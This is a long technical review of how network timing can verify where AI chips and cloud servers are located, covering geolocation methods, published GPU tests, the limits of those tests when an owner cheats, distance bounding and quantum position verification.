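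Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, then set out to check 2,269 such servers from seven providers, which together claimed to have servers in 222 countries and territories. The researchers needed to know only each server's country, but their method had to work worldwide. They also wanted each estimated region to contain the server's true location, even if this made the region large.

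They first rebuilt CBG, Octant and Spotter and tested them on 190 computers whose owners (40 volunteers and 150 paid contributors) reported their positions to within about 10 km. The landmarks came from RIPE Atlas, a public worldwide network of measuring devices. These are small "probes", mostly in volunteers' homes and offices, and a smaller number of better-connected "anchors".

CBG, the simplest method, did best, and its region contained the computer 90 per cent of the time. The Octant version missed about half of the computers, and half of Spotter's regions missed by more than 10,000 km. The centres of the regions were about equally far from the computer for all the methods, but CBG's regions were usually large enough to include it.

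The comparison is a little unfair to Octant and Spotter. Weinberg and colleagues had to leave out Octant's router measurements and guess some details of Spotter. Most contributors used a web browser on Windows, which added a lot of noise, and CBG tolerates noise well because it keeps only the fastest times. But their explanation is convincing. Octant and Spotter use the slow measurements as well as the fast ones, and over long distances the slow ones mostly reflect congestion and detours. Weinberg and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which simple models worked better than elaborate ones in China, possibly because of severe congestion there.

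CBG still missed one computer in ten, so CBG++ made two changes. The first was to set a minimum calibrated speed. A one-way time above 237 milliseconds might involve a high-orbit satellite, which can connect almost any two places, so it doesn't help locate the target. No target can be farther away than half the Earth's circumference, about 20,040 km. Dividing this distance by 237 milliseconds gives the minimum speed for every landmark, which is 84.5 km per millisecond one way, or about 42 km per millisecond of RTT.

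The second change uses physical bounds to check the calibrated ones. CBG++ draws a fibre-limit circle and a calibrated circle for each landmark. It finds the area where the most fibre-limit circles overlap and discards any calibrated circle that doesn't touch this area. It then finds the area where the most remaining calibrated circles overlap. Each of the same 190 computers was inside its new region.

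About 90 per cent of the VPN servers ignored pings, so Weinberg and colleagues had to send messages through the servers to the landmarks. The measured times therefore included the leg between their own computer in Frankfurt and the server. To remove that leg's share, they had the computer ping itself through the server and subtracted 49 per cent of the time this took.

They called a provider's claim false if the region lay entirely outside the claimed country, credible if it lay entirely inside, and uncertain otherwise. After they used lists of known data centres to settle some borderline cases, 989 claims were credible, 642 were uncertain and 638 were false. In 401 of the false cases, the server wasn't on the claimed continent.

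The regions CBG++ produced contained the true location of every test computer, but the method almost certainly failed for at least one server in a group of twenty. These servers had the same provider and neighbouring addresses, and were "practically certain" to be in one data centre. No single point lay inside all twenty regions, so if the servers were together, at least one region excluded their true location.

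### Testing a claim instead of searching the map

A checker testing a claimed location doesn't need to draw a region. ICLab, a censorship-monitoring project, uses a simpler test that both Weinberg and Cho describe. For each landmark, it calculates how fast the signal would have had to travel to reach the nearest border of the claimed country and return in the measured time. If that speed exceeds a set limit for any landmark, ICLab rejects the claim.

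The limit is 153 km per millisecond one way, or about 77 km per millisecond of RTT, well below the speed of light in fibre. Suppose a landmark is 1,800 km from the claimed country and measures an RTT of 20 milliseconds. The implied speed is 90 km per millisecond of RTT, so ICLab rejects the claim, although a good fibre route could reach that speed. The fast route between Paris and Northern Virginia, which broke the 4/9 rule, breaks this limit too. But ICLab would still have accepted a claim of "United States", because the limit allows about 5,900 km at that route's RTT and Maine is about 5,100 km from Paris. Measuring to the nearest border makes a country-level test more forgiving, except when the server is near that border.

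Sheng and colleagues ask how far the target could be from its claimed location. If a landmark is a distance D from the claimed location and its distance limit is L, the greatest possible error in a given direction is

R = √(L² − D² sin²α) − D cos α

where α is the angle between that direction and the one pointing straight away from the landmark. In the worked example, A is 200 km from the target and its calibrated bound is 240 km. If the target's claim is true, A's measurement still allows it to be up to 40 km farther from A, or up to 440 km away on the other side. Landmarks in other directions have to close that gap.

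Their calibration also replaces CBG's straight line with a curve that only has to rise with delay. They found the curve 10 per cent more accurate. With 450 measuring servers, the greatest possible error was under 100 km for about 45 per cent of honest hosts and under 1,000 km for about 95 per cent. These distances depend on the calibration, so they are not physical guarantees.

### Choosing nearby landmarks from a large pool

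Distant landmarks rarely help narrow down a target's location. When Weinberg and colleagues measured each test computer from all 250 anchors, a large majority of the circles were so big that removing them left the region unchanged. They therefore used three anchors on each continent to identify the target's continent, then 25 randomly chosen landmarks on that continent to narrow down the location. A mistake in the first stage can lead to choosing landmarks on the wrong continent in the second, but it is an efficient way to start when the target could be anywhere.

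Even this was slow with hundreds of targets, and testing each of the larger VPN providers took a full day. Pinging a target from every landmark at once can also look like an attack. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for the smallest set of landmarks that would give the same verdicts as a full pool of 780 anchors, using ICLab's test on 559 VPN servers.

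Fourteen landmarks chosen at random gave the same verdict as the full pool for 90 per cent of the servers. It took about 50 to reach 95 per cent and 180 to reach 97.5 per cent. The best method chose the first 100 landmarks at random, then added others one at a time. It gave priority to landmarks run by network operators not yet in the set and, among these, to those farthest from the landmarks already chosen. With 280 landmarks, 36 per cent of the pool, the method matched every verdict and cut the number of pings from about 1.3 million to 470,000.

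Choosing landmarks from different operators and cities helped more than choosing them from different countries, because choosing by country left too few landmarks in large countries. Adding the landmarks that had the longest RTTs to the existing set worked less well than adding those geographically farthest from it, because a landmark with a long RTT to everything may just have a bad connection.

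Cho and colleagues didn't know where the servers really were, so they could check only whether the smaller set of landmarks agreed with the full pool, not whether either was right. Every disagreement was a claim that the full pool rejected and the smaller set accepted, because dropping landmarks can remove evidence against a claim but never add any. Cho and colleagues also warn that the random part of the method might choose a less effective set of 280 landmarks another time.

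A chip with a declared site makes this much easier, because the checker can start with the landmarks closest to it.

### When the landmark is in the wrong place

Even a physical bound fails if the checker centers the circle on the wrong point. RIPE Atlas relies on probe hosts to mark their probes' positions on a map and update them after a move. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (Izhikevich, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked these positions with data from January 2019 to April 2026.

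Every probe regularly contacts the root servers at the top of the internet's naming system, and RIPE Atlas records how long each reply takes. Izhikevich and colleagues looked for replies that arrived sooner than light in fibre could have made the round trip from the probe's recorded position. They allowed 100 km for errors in the servers' positions, flagged a probe only if servers from two separate operators replied impossibly fast, and excluded probes on Starlink, whose satellite links can be faster than fibre.

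Researchers found that 731 probes, 2.4 per cent of the total, were not at their recorded positions, and about half of these were probably at least 1,000 km away. One owner moved a probe from Germany to Brunei and didn't correct the record for over a year. The share of probes with impossible timings at any one time rose from 0.23 per cent in January 2019 to 1.23 per cent in April 2026. The true figures are probably higher, because a slow route can hide a wrong position.

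A few misplaced landmarks can cause many location errors. Over a year, RIPE's location service used about 2,800 probes to locate 98,000 addresses, choosing the probe with the shortest delay to each one. Twenty-eight of those probes were probably misplaced, and they may have caused the service to put 1,125 addresses in the wrong city.

When RIPE Atlas contacted the owners of 258 suspect probes, 103 replied and 93 corrected the position. Four of the ten who disagreed were renting virtual servers and had checked that the servers were in the right country. Probes in hosting companies' networks were about two and a half times as likely to be misplaced, perhaps because the person running one has never seen the machine. Anyone who sets up landmarks for AI chips on rented servers would face the same problem. Anchors are more reliable, but an earlier study that Izhikevich and colleagues cite still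 removed 9 of 723.

### What a circle of the wrong size costs

A calibrated bound buys precision by giving up certainty. Whether that is a good trade depends on the question the checker is asking.

| Question | If the circle is too large | If the circle is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Can we rule out a forbidden country? | A compliant chip gets an inconclusive result | A chip in the forbidden country may get clearance |
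| Is the chip at its declared site? | A false declaration may go unnoticed | A true declaration may look false |

A physical bound can only be too large, as long as the landmark's position is right and no signal travels faster than the assumed speed. A calibrated bound can also be too small, and the result may not show the error. In the worked example, the smallest region did not contain the target. If a border had run between that region and the target, the check would have cleared a chip on the forbidden side. An owner could also try to cause this error deliberately by using dark fibre.

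A calibrated bound should therefore not be the only reason for clearing a chip or accusing its owner. It works well where a mistake does little harm, as when a website guesses a visitor's language, or where someone will catch the mistake. A checker can use a calibrated region to decide which landmarks to try next, or which inconclusive chips to ask about first.

It also works for conclusions about large groups. Placing a few of the 2,269 VPN servers in the wrong region would not change the finding that providers often misstate where their servers are, especially since hundreds of the servers were not on the continent the provider claimed. Individual results near a border are much less reliable. When Weinberg and colleagues compared CBG++ with ICLab's test, almost all the servers on which the two methods disagreed were near a border.

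## How precisely have AI chips and cloud servers been located so far?

The most precise public test on a current AI chip appears to be from June 2026. A public measuring device got a reply from the host machine of a rented B200 in 0.79 milliseconds, so at the speed of light in fibre the machine was at most 79 km away. The only other evidence from AI chips is a similar test on an older GPU and a demonstration on H100s with no published distance. The rest of the evidence comes from ordinary computers and internet hosts.

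### Three different numbers called precision

People use "precision" for at least three things, and a method can look much better by one than by another.

The *error of a best guess* is the distance between the single point a method picks and the target's true location. Researchers can calculate it only when they know that location. It describes how well the method did in a trial but puts no limit on where the next chip could be.

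The *radius of the tightest circle* is the smallest distance limit from any one landmark. If that limit is sound, the chip is inside the circle.

The *size of the feasible region* depends on all the circles. Some researchers report it as an area. Others report the distance from the declared site to the farthest point of the region, which is more useful for testing a declaration.

In the earlier example with landmarks A, B and C, the same pings gave a best guess about 9 km from the target, a tightest calibrated circle with a radius of 240 km, and a feasible region of 7,200 km², equal in area to a circle with a radius of 48 km. A vendor could truthfully advertise an error of 9 km, even though the region would have included land on both sides of a border running 30 km from the target in any direction.

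### The H100 prototype

Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful but "rudimentary" prototype for H100s. Transformer also describes a successful H100 demonstration, with landmarks running on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says "working prototypes already exist" on H100s.

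Neither Transformer nor the CAIS Action Fund names the builders or gives the number of chips, their distance to the landmarks, or a measured precision. The demonstration suggests that an H100 can answer timed challenges from ordinary cloud servers, which would save a checker from installing its own. Without a measured precision, it is not evidence of how closely timing can locate an H100.

The CAIS Action Fund gives a figure of "within ~50 miles" (about 80 km) for ping-based checks in general, but cites no experiment. The figure is close to the B200's 79 km, so it is achievable in a good location, but it is not the H100 prototype's result, and a checker should not expect it everywhere. Nvidia's own software has no clearer figure, and The Decoder, citing a Reuters report, describes its accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based services.

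### Two rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay tested the B200 twice. The first round produced the 3,168 km circle that couldn't exclude Reykjavik. The rented machine had pinged 48 landmarks and got times for 30 of them, the shortest about 32 milliseconds. (The paper counts 9 of 11 decoy locations as rejected, but its list contains ten decoys and the declared site, so nine of ten seems to be the right score.)

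Two other clues pointed to Sofia, the declared site. The machine's internet address belonged to a Bulgarian operator, and its traffic entered the network of Cloudflare, a web-services company, in Sofia. Alpay and Alpay used these clues to dismiss Reykjavik. That is reasonable for a customer checking an invoice, but neither clue limits how far away the machine could be.

For the second round, they reversed the direction and had RIPE Atlas probes around the world contact the machine. It didn't answer pings, so the probes timed its response on an open port. Of the 169 probes that got a response, one reported an RTT below a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant recorded position. Alpay and Alpay looked for the location consistent with the most circles and discarded that probe. The other 168 placed the B200 "within 44 km of its claimed datacentre" and excluded all 11 decoys.

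The paper doesn't define the 44 km figure. It may be the distance from a best guess to the data centre, or the distance from the data centre to the farthest edge of the region. In the first case, the machine could still be well over 44 km from the data centre. The 79 km circle is easier to interpret because it follows from the 0.79-millisecond RTT. If the owner might have a line faster than ordinary fibre, the same RTT allows a radius of about 119 km.

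Sofia is about 50 km from Serbia. If the nearest probe was in the city, a circle with a 79 km radius around it would include some Serbian territory, so even a result this good might not prove that the chip was in Bulgaria, though it would easily prove that the chip was not in China.

The other GPU was a V100, a much older Nvidia model. With 167 landmarks, Alpay and Alpay placed it within 270 km of its declared site and again excluded 11 decoys. The tightest circle had a radius of 298 km.

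The B200 result depends heavily on one probe, whose circle is far smaller than a typical one. If the probe's owner had marked it 50 km from its real position, the other circles would probably still have overlapped with its circle, and nobody would have noticed the error. Searching for the most consistent location removes gross errors, like the impossible reading, more reliably than small ones. The paper gives the identifier of the public measurement, so anyone can download the timings and repeat the calculation.

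The test also timed the host machine's network software, not the GPU, which Alpay and Alpay identify separately through a hardware fingerprint. If the chip had to sign each challenge, it would take longer to reply. One millisecond of signing time would widen the 79 km circle to 179 km, unless the checker could safely subtract that time.

### A campus computer in place of a cloud machine

The smallest error in these experiments, 22 km, comes from *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025), which aimed to let cloud customers check where a provider runs their virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. *GeoFINDR* measured delays from inside the virtual machine because a ping from outside may reach only a proxy at the edge of the provider's network.

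Their method doesn't convert delays into distances with one formula. For one of the RIPE Atlas anchors they examined, other anchors with an RTT of about 20 milliseconds were anywhere from 250 to 1,100 km away. They look instead for anchors whose delays resemble those of the machine:

1. The software picks 16 anchors spread out around the declared location and pings each one.
2. For each of these, it looks up which other anchors have an RTT within 35 per cent of the machine's. RIPE Atlas anchors measure each other continuously, so the data already exist.
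3. The anchors that match most often are probably near the machine. The software pings them and takes an average of their positions, weighted by delay.
4. If the average is 100 km or more from where the search started, the software repeats the search from the new point.

The output is a best guess. There is no distance limit and no feasible region.

A computer on a campus in Évry, about 25 km south of Paris, stood in for a virtual machine in a data centre. Ider and Laurent ran the audit with 24 declared locations: the true one and 23 false ones, including London, Tokyo and Kinshasa. The error was 22.1 km for the true declaration and averaged 22.4 km for the false ones, so the search ended in the Paris area whichever location was declared.

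Those errors are about the distance from Évry to Paris, so always answering "Paris" would have been about as accurate. They also hardly varied (the standard deviation was 1.9 km), so the software probably placed its estimate near the cluster of anchors in and around Paris each time.

Ider and Laurent then removed the anchors in the Paris area, leaving Reims and Tours, 135 and 185 km away, as the closest. The error rose to 304 km for the true declaration and to an average of 164 km for the false ones. Only 4 of the 24 audits came within 50 km, and the worst was off by 422 km. The true declaration was audited only once, so its larger error may be due to chance.

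Even with the larger errors, the method could expose the false declarations as a group, because they were an average of 3,400 km from Évry. But with an estimate 304 km away, the true declaration would also have failed, because Ider and Laurent treat a declaration as a lie if it is farther from the estimate than a set tolerance, here 100 km.

The 22 km figure is also partly a result of tuning. Ider and Laurent chose their settings by trying many values on the same computer, and some gave much larger errors. When they widened the matching range from 35 to 105 per cent, two very distant anchors entered the average and the mean error rose to 4,251 km. Another site might need different settings, and a customer who doesn't know the true location would have no way to find them.

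Measuring from inside also lets a dishonest provider alter the times, because the provider controls the machine that records them. Ider and Laurent leave tampering for future work. For AI chips, the owner is the party who might cheat, so the landmark has to measure the times.

Earlier cloud experiments had larger errors. Ider and Laurent list a median error of 166 km for CBDG, the first software of this kind, and average errors of 88.5 km for IGOD and 139 km for SPLITTER. VLOC, which also measured from inside the virtual machine but used websites as landmarks, had an error of 150 km at best. These figures can't be ranked fairly because they mix medians, averages and best cases from different sites, but all of them measure the distance between the best-guess location and the true one, and most are around 100 km or more.

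### Several hundred hosts in North America

Sheng and colleagues ran the broadest test, though none of their targets was an AI chip. They used 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the United States as honest hosts and calculated the farthest each could be from its claimed location. This is the third kind of precision, the extent of the feasible region. They ran the test with three sets of measuring servers. The two smaller sets were rented from public clouds, and the largest consisted of RIPE Atlas devices.

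| Measuring servers | Hosts with a greatest possible error under 100 km | Under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

The researchers also tested false claims that 206 devices in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico were in the mainland United States. The greatest possible error exceeded 1,000 km for every false claim, so a cutoff at that distance would have rejected them all. It would also have rejected 5 per cent of the honest hosts when 450 servers took the measurements, 15 per cent with 37 servers and 20 per cent with 22. Raising the cutoff to 1,500 km reduced the honest rejections to 2 per cent with 450 servers, but let through about a tenth of the false claims.

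All these figures use calibrated bounds. When Sheng and colleagues used the speed of light in fibre instead, only 67 per cent of honest hosts had regions that stayed within 1,000 km of their claimed locations, even with 450 measuring servers. With the straight-line calibration from constraint-based geolocation, the share was about 85 per cent.

AI data centres might be located more precisely than this, because many RIPE Atlas devices use home connections. But the largest test had an advantage, since its targets and measuring servers came from the same network of devices. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

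Sheng and colleagues also describe VerLoc, an earlier system for decentralised networks that Kohls and Diaz published in 2022. VerLoc returns the most likely location and a confidence score. Because this location is a best guess, its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the greatest possible errors above.

### Why the nearest landmark largely decides the result

A simple model shows why one close landmark can matter more than a hundred distant ones. Suppose a landmark is a distance D from the chip, the network route takes k times as long as a straight fibre would, and fixed overhead adds e kilometres to the limit. The radius of its circle is then

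r = kD + e

Bozkurt and colleagues' median for k was about 2.1, and half a millisecond of overhead makes e equal to 50 km. With these values, the radius would be 92 km for a landmark 20 km away, 1,100 km for one 500 km away, and 4,250 km for one 2,000 km away.

The large circles usually don't rule out any part of the small one. Every point in the 92 km circle is within 112 km of the chip, and so within 612 km of the landmark that is 500 km away. That landmark's circle has a radius of 1,100 km, so it contains the whole small circle. It could rule out part of the small circle only if the RTT were below 6.1 milliseconds. Light in a straight fibre would take 5 milliseconds for the round trip, and most routes are too indirect to get below 6.1.

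Alpay and Alpay had almost the same number of landmarks for the B200 (168) as for the V100 (167), yet the V100's tightest circle was nearly four times as wide. They attribute the difference to how far each chip was from the nearest reliable landmark. Ider and Laurent's error rose at least sevenfold when they removed the anchors around Paris and kept those in the rest of Western Europe.

A landmark has to be near the chip on the network as well as on the map. Sheng and colleagues think their larger sets of servers did better because they covered more internet providers. They suggest that the few honest hosts that remained hard to place had poor connections to neighbouring providers. If a chip and a landmark across the street exchange traffic through another city, the landmark is no more useful than one in that city.

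### What remains untested

Two GPUs are too few to estimate how often a check would succeed, or what share of compliant data centres would get a circle of 79 km, 298 km or 3,168 km. The larger samples consist of ordinary internet hosts, and Ider and Laurent's results all come from one computer.

The tests were also brief. Ider and Laurent's audits took an average of about half a minute to under seven minutes, depending on the landmarks and the declaration. Alpay and Alpay ran one GPU for six hours, but they were testing the stability of its hardware fingerprint, not its location. A real programme would check the same chips for months or years, while network routes change and landmarks fail or move.

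The known test sites are unlike Malaysia and Singapore, the places on the smuggling routes where a checker would most want an answer. The B200 was in Bulgaria, the campus computer in France, and Sheng and colleagues' honest hosts in the United States. Ider and Laurent point out that RIPE Atlas landmarks are concentrated in large cities and leave gaps elsewhere, and some Asian network routes, like the one between Seoul and Shanghai, can be very slow. Results in Southeast Asia might still be good, particularly with landmarks in the same city as the chips, but that has to be measured.

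Finally, there is hardly any evidence on owners who resist. Nobody tried to cheat in the B200 test. Ider and Laurent assume a provider with private fibre but didn't test one, and their false declarations only changed the starting point of the search. Sheng and colleagues had eight hosts in Europe and South America claim US locations through VPNs, which are a crude way to cheat. The detour made the claims easier to reject, raising the greatest possible error from at least 5,000 km without a VPN to more than 9,000 km in the worst cases.

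Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for a more serious trial, an 18-month project on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose how to attack the system without telling Lucid in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. One aim is to detect GPUs moved without permission. Lucid plans to do this with hardware identities and audits of where the servers are, not by timing messages, so the trial won't settle how precisely delays can locate chips.

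### The results side by side

| Target | Landmarks | Result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 prototype | Google Cloud Run servers | No published distance | – |
| B200, first round | 30 | 3,168 km | Radius of the tightest circle |
| B200, second round | 168 | 79 km | Radius of the tightest circle |
| | | 44 km | Undefined distance from the declared site |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Radius of the tightest circle |
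| | | 270 km | Undefined distance from the declared site |
| Campus computer, Paris anchors included | 16 per search | 22 km | Error of a best guess |
| Campus computer, Paris anchors removed | 16 per search | 304 km (true declaration); 164 km on average (false ones) | Error of a best guess |
| 450 US hosts | 37 | Under 1,000 km for about 85% | Extent of the feasible region, from calibrated bounds |
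| 450 US hosts | 450 | Under 1,000 km for about 95% | Extent of the feasible region, from calibrated bounds |
| 450 US hosts | 450 | Under 1,000 km for about 67% | Extent of the feasible region, from the fibre limit |

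## What can timing guarantee if the chip's owner may cheat?

Almost every test so far has measured how accurately timing locates a machine whose owner isn't resisting. Cryptographers have studied owners who cheat since the 1990s. They have shown that if only one device holds a secret key, timing can set an upper limit on the distance to that key, even when the owner lies about everything else. But no exchange of ordinary timed messages can prove that a device is at a particular place if several devices share the same secrets.

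### Timing a device that wants to look closer

Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first distance-bounding protocol in 1993. It was meant for cases such as a door that should open only for a card a few metres away. A thief at the door might forward its questions to a real card across town and send back the card's signed answers. The signatures would be genuine, so the door could detect the relay only by how long the answers took.

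1. The card picks n random bits and keeps them secret. It sends the door a commitment, a scrambled version that reveals nothing about the bits and that the card can later unscramble in only one way.
2. The door sends one random bit. The card compares it with the first of its own bits and replies at once, with 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The door times the exchange, and the two repeat it for each remaining bit.
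3. The card opens the commitment and signs a record of every bit sent and received.
4. The door checks the signature, the commitment and all the replies. It converts the longest of the n times into a maximum distance.

If the card is farther away than claimed, it can reply in time only by sending each answer before the door's bit arrives. It has its own bit but must guess the door's, so it is right half the time. The chance of getting all n rounds right is 2 to the power of −n, which is about one in a million for 20 rounds and one in a trillion for 40.

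Without the commitment, the card could send any n bits early and afterwards report whichever secret bits made them correct. The signature protects against a thief who queries the real card in advance with made-up bits, works out its secret bits, and uses them to reply correctly to the door's bits. The card signs a record of the made-up bits, so the attack fails unless they all match the door's, which again has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

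A landmark checking a chip normally keeps the fastest reply, not the slowest. With one-bit rounds this would be unsafe, because a single lucky guess would produce a very short time. It is safe over the internet because one message can carry a long random number. The chance of guessing a 128-bit reply is 2^−128, and it remains negligible over twenty attempts. *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (Čapkun and Hubaux, 2006) adapts the protocol for radio devices in a similar way. The verifier sends a whole random number and starts its timer as the last bit leaves.

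### Why the device should do almost nothing while the clock runs

Comparing two bits takes a few nanoseconds on suitable hardware. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so Čapkun and Hubaux could expect a distance limit accurate to well under a metre. They conceded that only dedicated hardware was fast enough.

Signing takes much longer. If the chip signs while the clock is running, the landmark must either count the signing time as travel time or subtract an estimate of it that may be too large. In distance bounding, the chip signs after the timed exchange, so the landmark doesn't have to account for signing time.

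The hardware now has to keep the secret bits inside the device until the timed exchange is over. If the owner could read them before then, a helper near the landmark could give the right answers on time, and the chip would later sign a matching record. An AI chip would therefore have to do the quick comparison in circuitry that its owner can't read.

Čapkun and Hubaux also describe a less demanding method, authenticated ranging, in which the device measures its own processing time and reports it for the verifier to subtract. It resists outsiders as well as distance bounding does. But a dishonest device can exaggerate its processing time to appear closer than it is, which rules the method out if the owner controls the report. IAPS at one point describes a scheme in which the chip starts the exchange by sending a message containing the current time, while noting that the choice of who starts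 could affect security. If the owner can change the chip's clock, this time stamp likewise puts no limit on how far away the chip is.

The timed signal also has to be the fastest one available. Cheap equipment can time ultrasound because sound is slow, but an attacker who relays the message by radio, which is nearly a million times faster, can appear much closer than they are. The fibre limit has a mild form of the same weakness, because faster links exist.

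### Landmarks on every side

A dishonest device can't appear closer to a landmark than it is, but it can appear farther away by waiting before it replies. If all the landmarks are on one side of the device, waiting may be enough to fake a location. Čapkun and Hubaux showed that this fails when the claimed location is inside a triangle of landmarks. They call this way of checking locations verifiable multilateration.

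The proof uses the line midway between the claimed location and the true one. Every point on the claimed location's side is closer to that location than to the true one. If all three landmarks were on the other side, the whole triangle would be too, and the claimed location couldn't be inside it. So at least one landmark is closer to the claimed location than to the device, and the device would have to shorten its delay to that landmark. This holds whether the device is inside the triangle or a thousand kilometres away.

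The earlier worked example had landmarks A, B and C around a device. This time, the owner claims that the device is somewhere else in the triangle.

| Landmark | True distance | Distance from the false location | What the owner would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 km | 247 km | Add delay |
| B | 241 km | 339 km | Add delay |
| C | 268 km | 171 km | Remove delay |

The first two are easy. For the third, the reply would have to reach C about 0.65 milliseconds before light in a vacuum could complete the round trip.

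The full method finds the position that best fits all the measured distances, then applies two tests. Each measured distance must agree with that position to within a set tolerance, and the position must lie inside a triangle of landmarks. If the device makes one distance appear longer, the three distances no longer fit any position and the first test fails. The verifier can't tell which distance is wrong with only three landmarks, but with more it can compare results from different triangles.

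The tolerance determines how far a cheater can shift the result, but if it is too small, the method rejects honest devices because of ordinary measurement error. Čapkun and Hubaux set the tolerance at three standard deviations. For the short-range radio equipment they considered, the standard deviation was under half a metre in the middle of the triangle and about a metre near the landmarks, so a cheater could shift the result by about three metres at most.

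For AI chips, this matters most when checking whether a chip is at its declared site. In the earlier example, a chip registered in Gdansk is actually in Kaliningrad. A landmark in Vilnius can't detect this, because Kaliningrad is closer to Vilnius than Gdansk is, so the owner can delay the chip's replies to match those expected from Gdansk. A landmark in Gdansk or to the west of it can, because the chip is too far away to reply as quickly as it would from Gdansk. In principle, one such landmark is enough if Kaliningrad is the only concern, and landmarks have to surround the site only if the chip could be in any direction.

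### Several devices with the same secrets

The triangle argument assumes that one device answers all the landmarks. Čapkun and Hubaux saw that it fails if an attacker can clone the device and put a copy near each landmark. Each copy can then add whatever delay the false location requires, so the landmarks measure the same delays as they would from a single device at that location.

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that no protocol can fix this. The theorem covers any number of landmarks at known points surrounding the claimed location. The landmarks can coordinate over a private channel and send any number of messages at the speed of light. Several cheating devices, none of them at the claimed location, cooperate against the landmarks and can also communicate secretly. The proof depends on the assumption that an honest device has no credential except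 its location, so the cheating devices know everything it would know.

Under these conditions, cheating devices can always give the landmarks the same replies at the same times as an honest device would. This never takes more cheating devices than there are landmarks. Each cheating device is closer to its landmark than the claimed location is, which saves enough time for it to learn what the other landmarks sent.

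Stronger encryption doesn't help, because Chandran and colleagues showed that the result holds even if the cheating devices have only ordinary computing power and can't break any codes. Chandran and colleagues also found attacks on earlier schemes that used hidden or moving landmarks to get around the problem. These attacks apply when a device finds out whether it passed, which is common.

The theorem limits where the cheating devices can be. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with two landmarks and a claimed location halfway between them, the devices must be in an egg-shaped region that contains both landmarks and grows with the time allowed for a reply. This does little for export controls, because the devices that answer don't have to be AI chips. If a chip's key leaked, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer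 for a chip in Shenzhen, and the landmark would correctly measure the distance to the computer.

Chandran and colleagues found one solution that needs no secret key. The landmarks broadcast more random data than all the cheaters together can capture and store. In the simplest version, one landmark sends a huge random stream and another sends a short key that picks out parts of it, timed so that the two meet at the claimed location. A device there can read the right parts as they pass. A cheater elsewhere gets the key too early or too late and hasn't kept enough of the stream. The idea suits radio better than the internet, where networks routinely store data along the way. The assumption that cheaters lack storage is also especially hard to justify in a data centre, which has plenty of it.

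### One key in one chip

The theorem no longer applies if the correct reply depends on a secret that exists in only one place. Chandran and colleagues note that the verifiers could arrange this by giving each future device tamper-proof hardware that contains a secret and can't be copied. The challenge then has to travel to that hardware, and the reply has to travel back. Accomplices can relay the messages, but they can't produce the reply or make the path shorter than a straight line. The RTT therefore limits how far away the secret can be, however many accomplices there are.

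Strictly, timing locates the key, not the processor beside it. If the key were in a removable module, the owner could leave the module in Malaysia and ship the rest of the machine to China. If another computer could use the key remotely, the chip could be far from the computer that seemed to be answering. A version of this problem arises because most AI accelerators can't run the check on their own, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to exchange messages with the landmarks for them. Under the implementation outline that builds on the IAPS study, this processor must only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed, and must not be able to copy the accelerator's credentials or use them from elsewhere.

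The physics is therefore the dependable part of the guarantee, and the weak point is that the key might be removed from the device. Čapkun and Hubaux warned that tamper-proofing has limits and suggested that verifiers could also recognise each device by small physical peculiarities of its signal, as mobile phone networks did to catch cloned phones. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) applies this idea to AI chips, because someone with physical access may be able to extract a stored key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sealed enclosure that would erase the key if the enclosure were tampered with.

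### Can quantum physics replace the key?

The attack in the theorem works because the cheating devices can copy whatever they intercept. Quantum position verification uses signals that nobody can copy. One landmark sends the device a quantum bit (qubit), carried for example by a photon's polarisation. Both landmarks also send ordinary random bits, timed to arrive together at the claimed location. The device combines these bits to work out how to measure the qubit, then sends the result to both landmarks.

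Suppose nobody is at the claimed location and there is one cheater on each side of it. One intercepts the qubit before it has the other landmark's bits. If it waits for them, it can still answer the nearer landmark on time, but its answer reaches the farther one too late. It could send its partner a copy of ordinary data, but an unknown qubit can't be copied. If it measures the qubit without waiting, it has to guess which measurement to make, and the resulting errors show up over many rounds.

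Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010), in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, proved that cheaters can defeat any quantum protocol for verifying location if they share an arbitrarily large entangled state, meaning a set of particles that give linked results when measured, even far apart. Researchers therefore design protocols that would take an unrealistic amount of entanglement or computing power to break. In some of them, adding ordinary bits to the challenge raises the amount of entanglement cheaters need, while the honest device still handles only one qubit at a time.

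In one of three experiments from 2026, Kavuri and colleagues placed two landmarks 195 metres apart and ran their protocol 335 times over two days, for two or four minutes each time. It confined the device to a region 4.5 times smaller by volume than an ordinary protocol with the same processing delays could have secured. The security proof doesn't require trusting the quantum equipment, but for the version they ran, it assumes that the cheaters share almost no entanglement at the start of each round.

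*Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026) reports trials over a longer distance, with the device between two landmarks and about 0.98 km from each. All five trials of ten million rounds each succeeded. The device took at most 247.8 nanoseconds to respond, which corresponds to a range of 74 metres.

*Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment. Photons often disappear in fibre, and in many protocols a cheater can avoid answering inconvenient rounds by claiming the photons were lost. In this experiment, the device creates entangled pairs of photons, keeps one photon from each pair and sends the other to a landmark. The landmark can ignore rounds in which its photon never arrives, because the photon is lost before anyone could know which measurement the round calls for.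 With a device about 60 metres away, the team collected enough data in under 22 minutes to place it within 58 metres of one landmark and 65 metres of the other.

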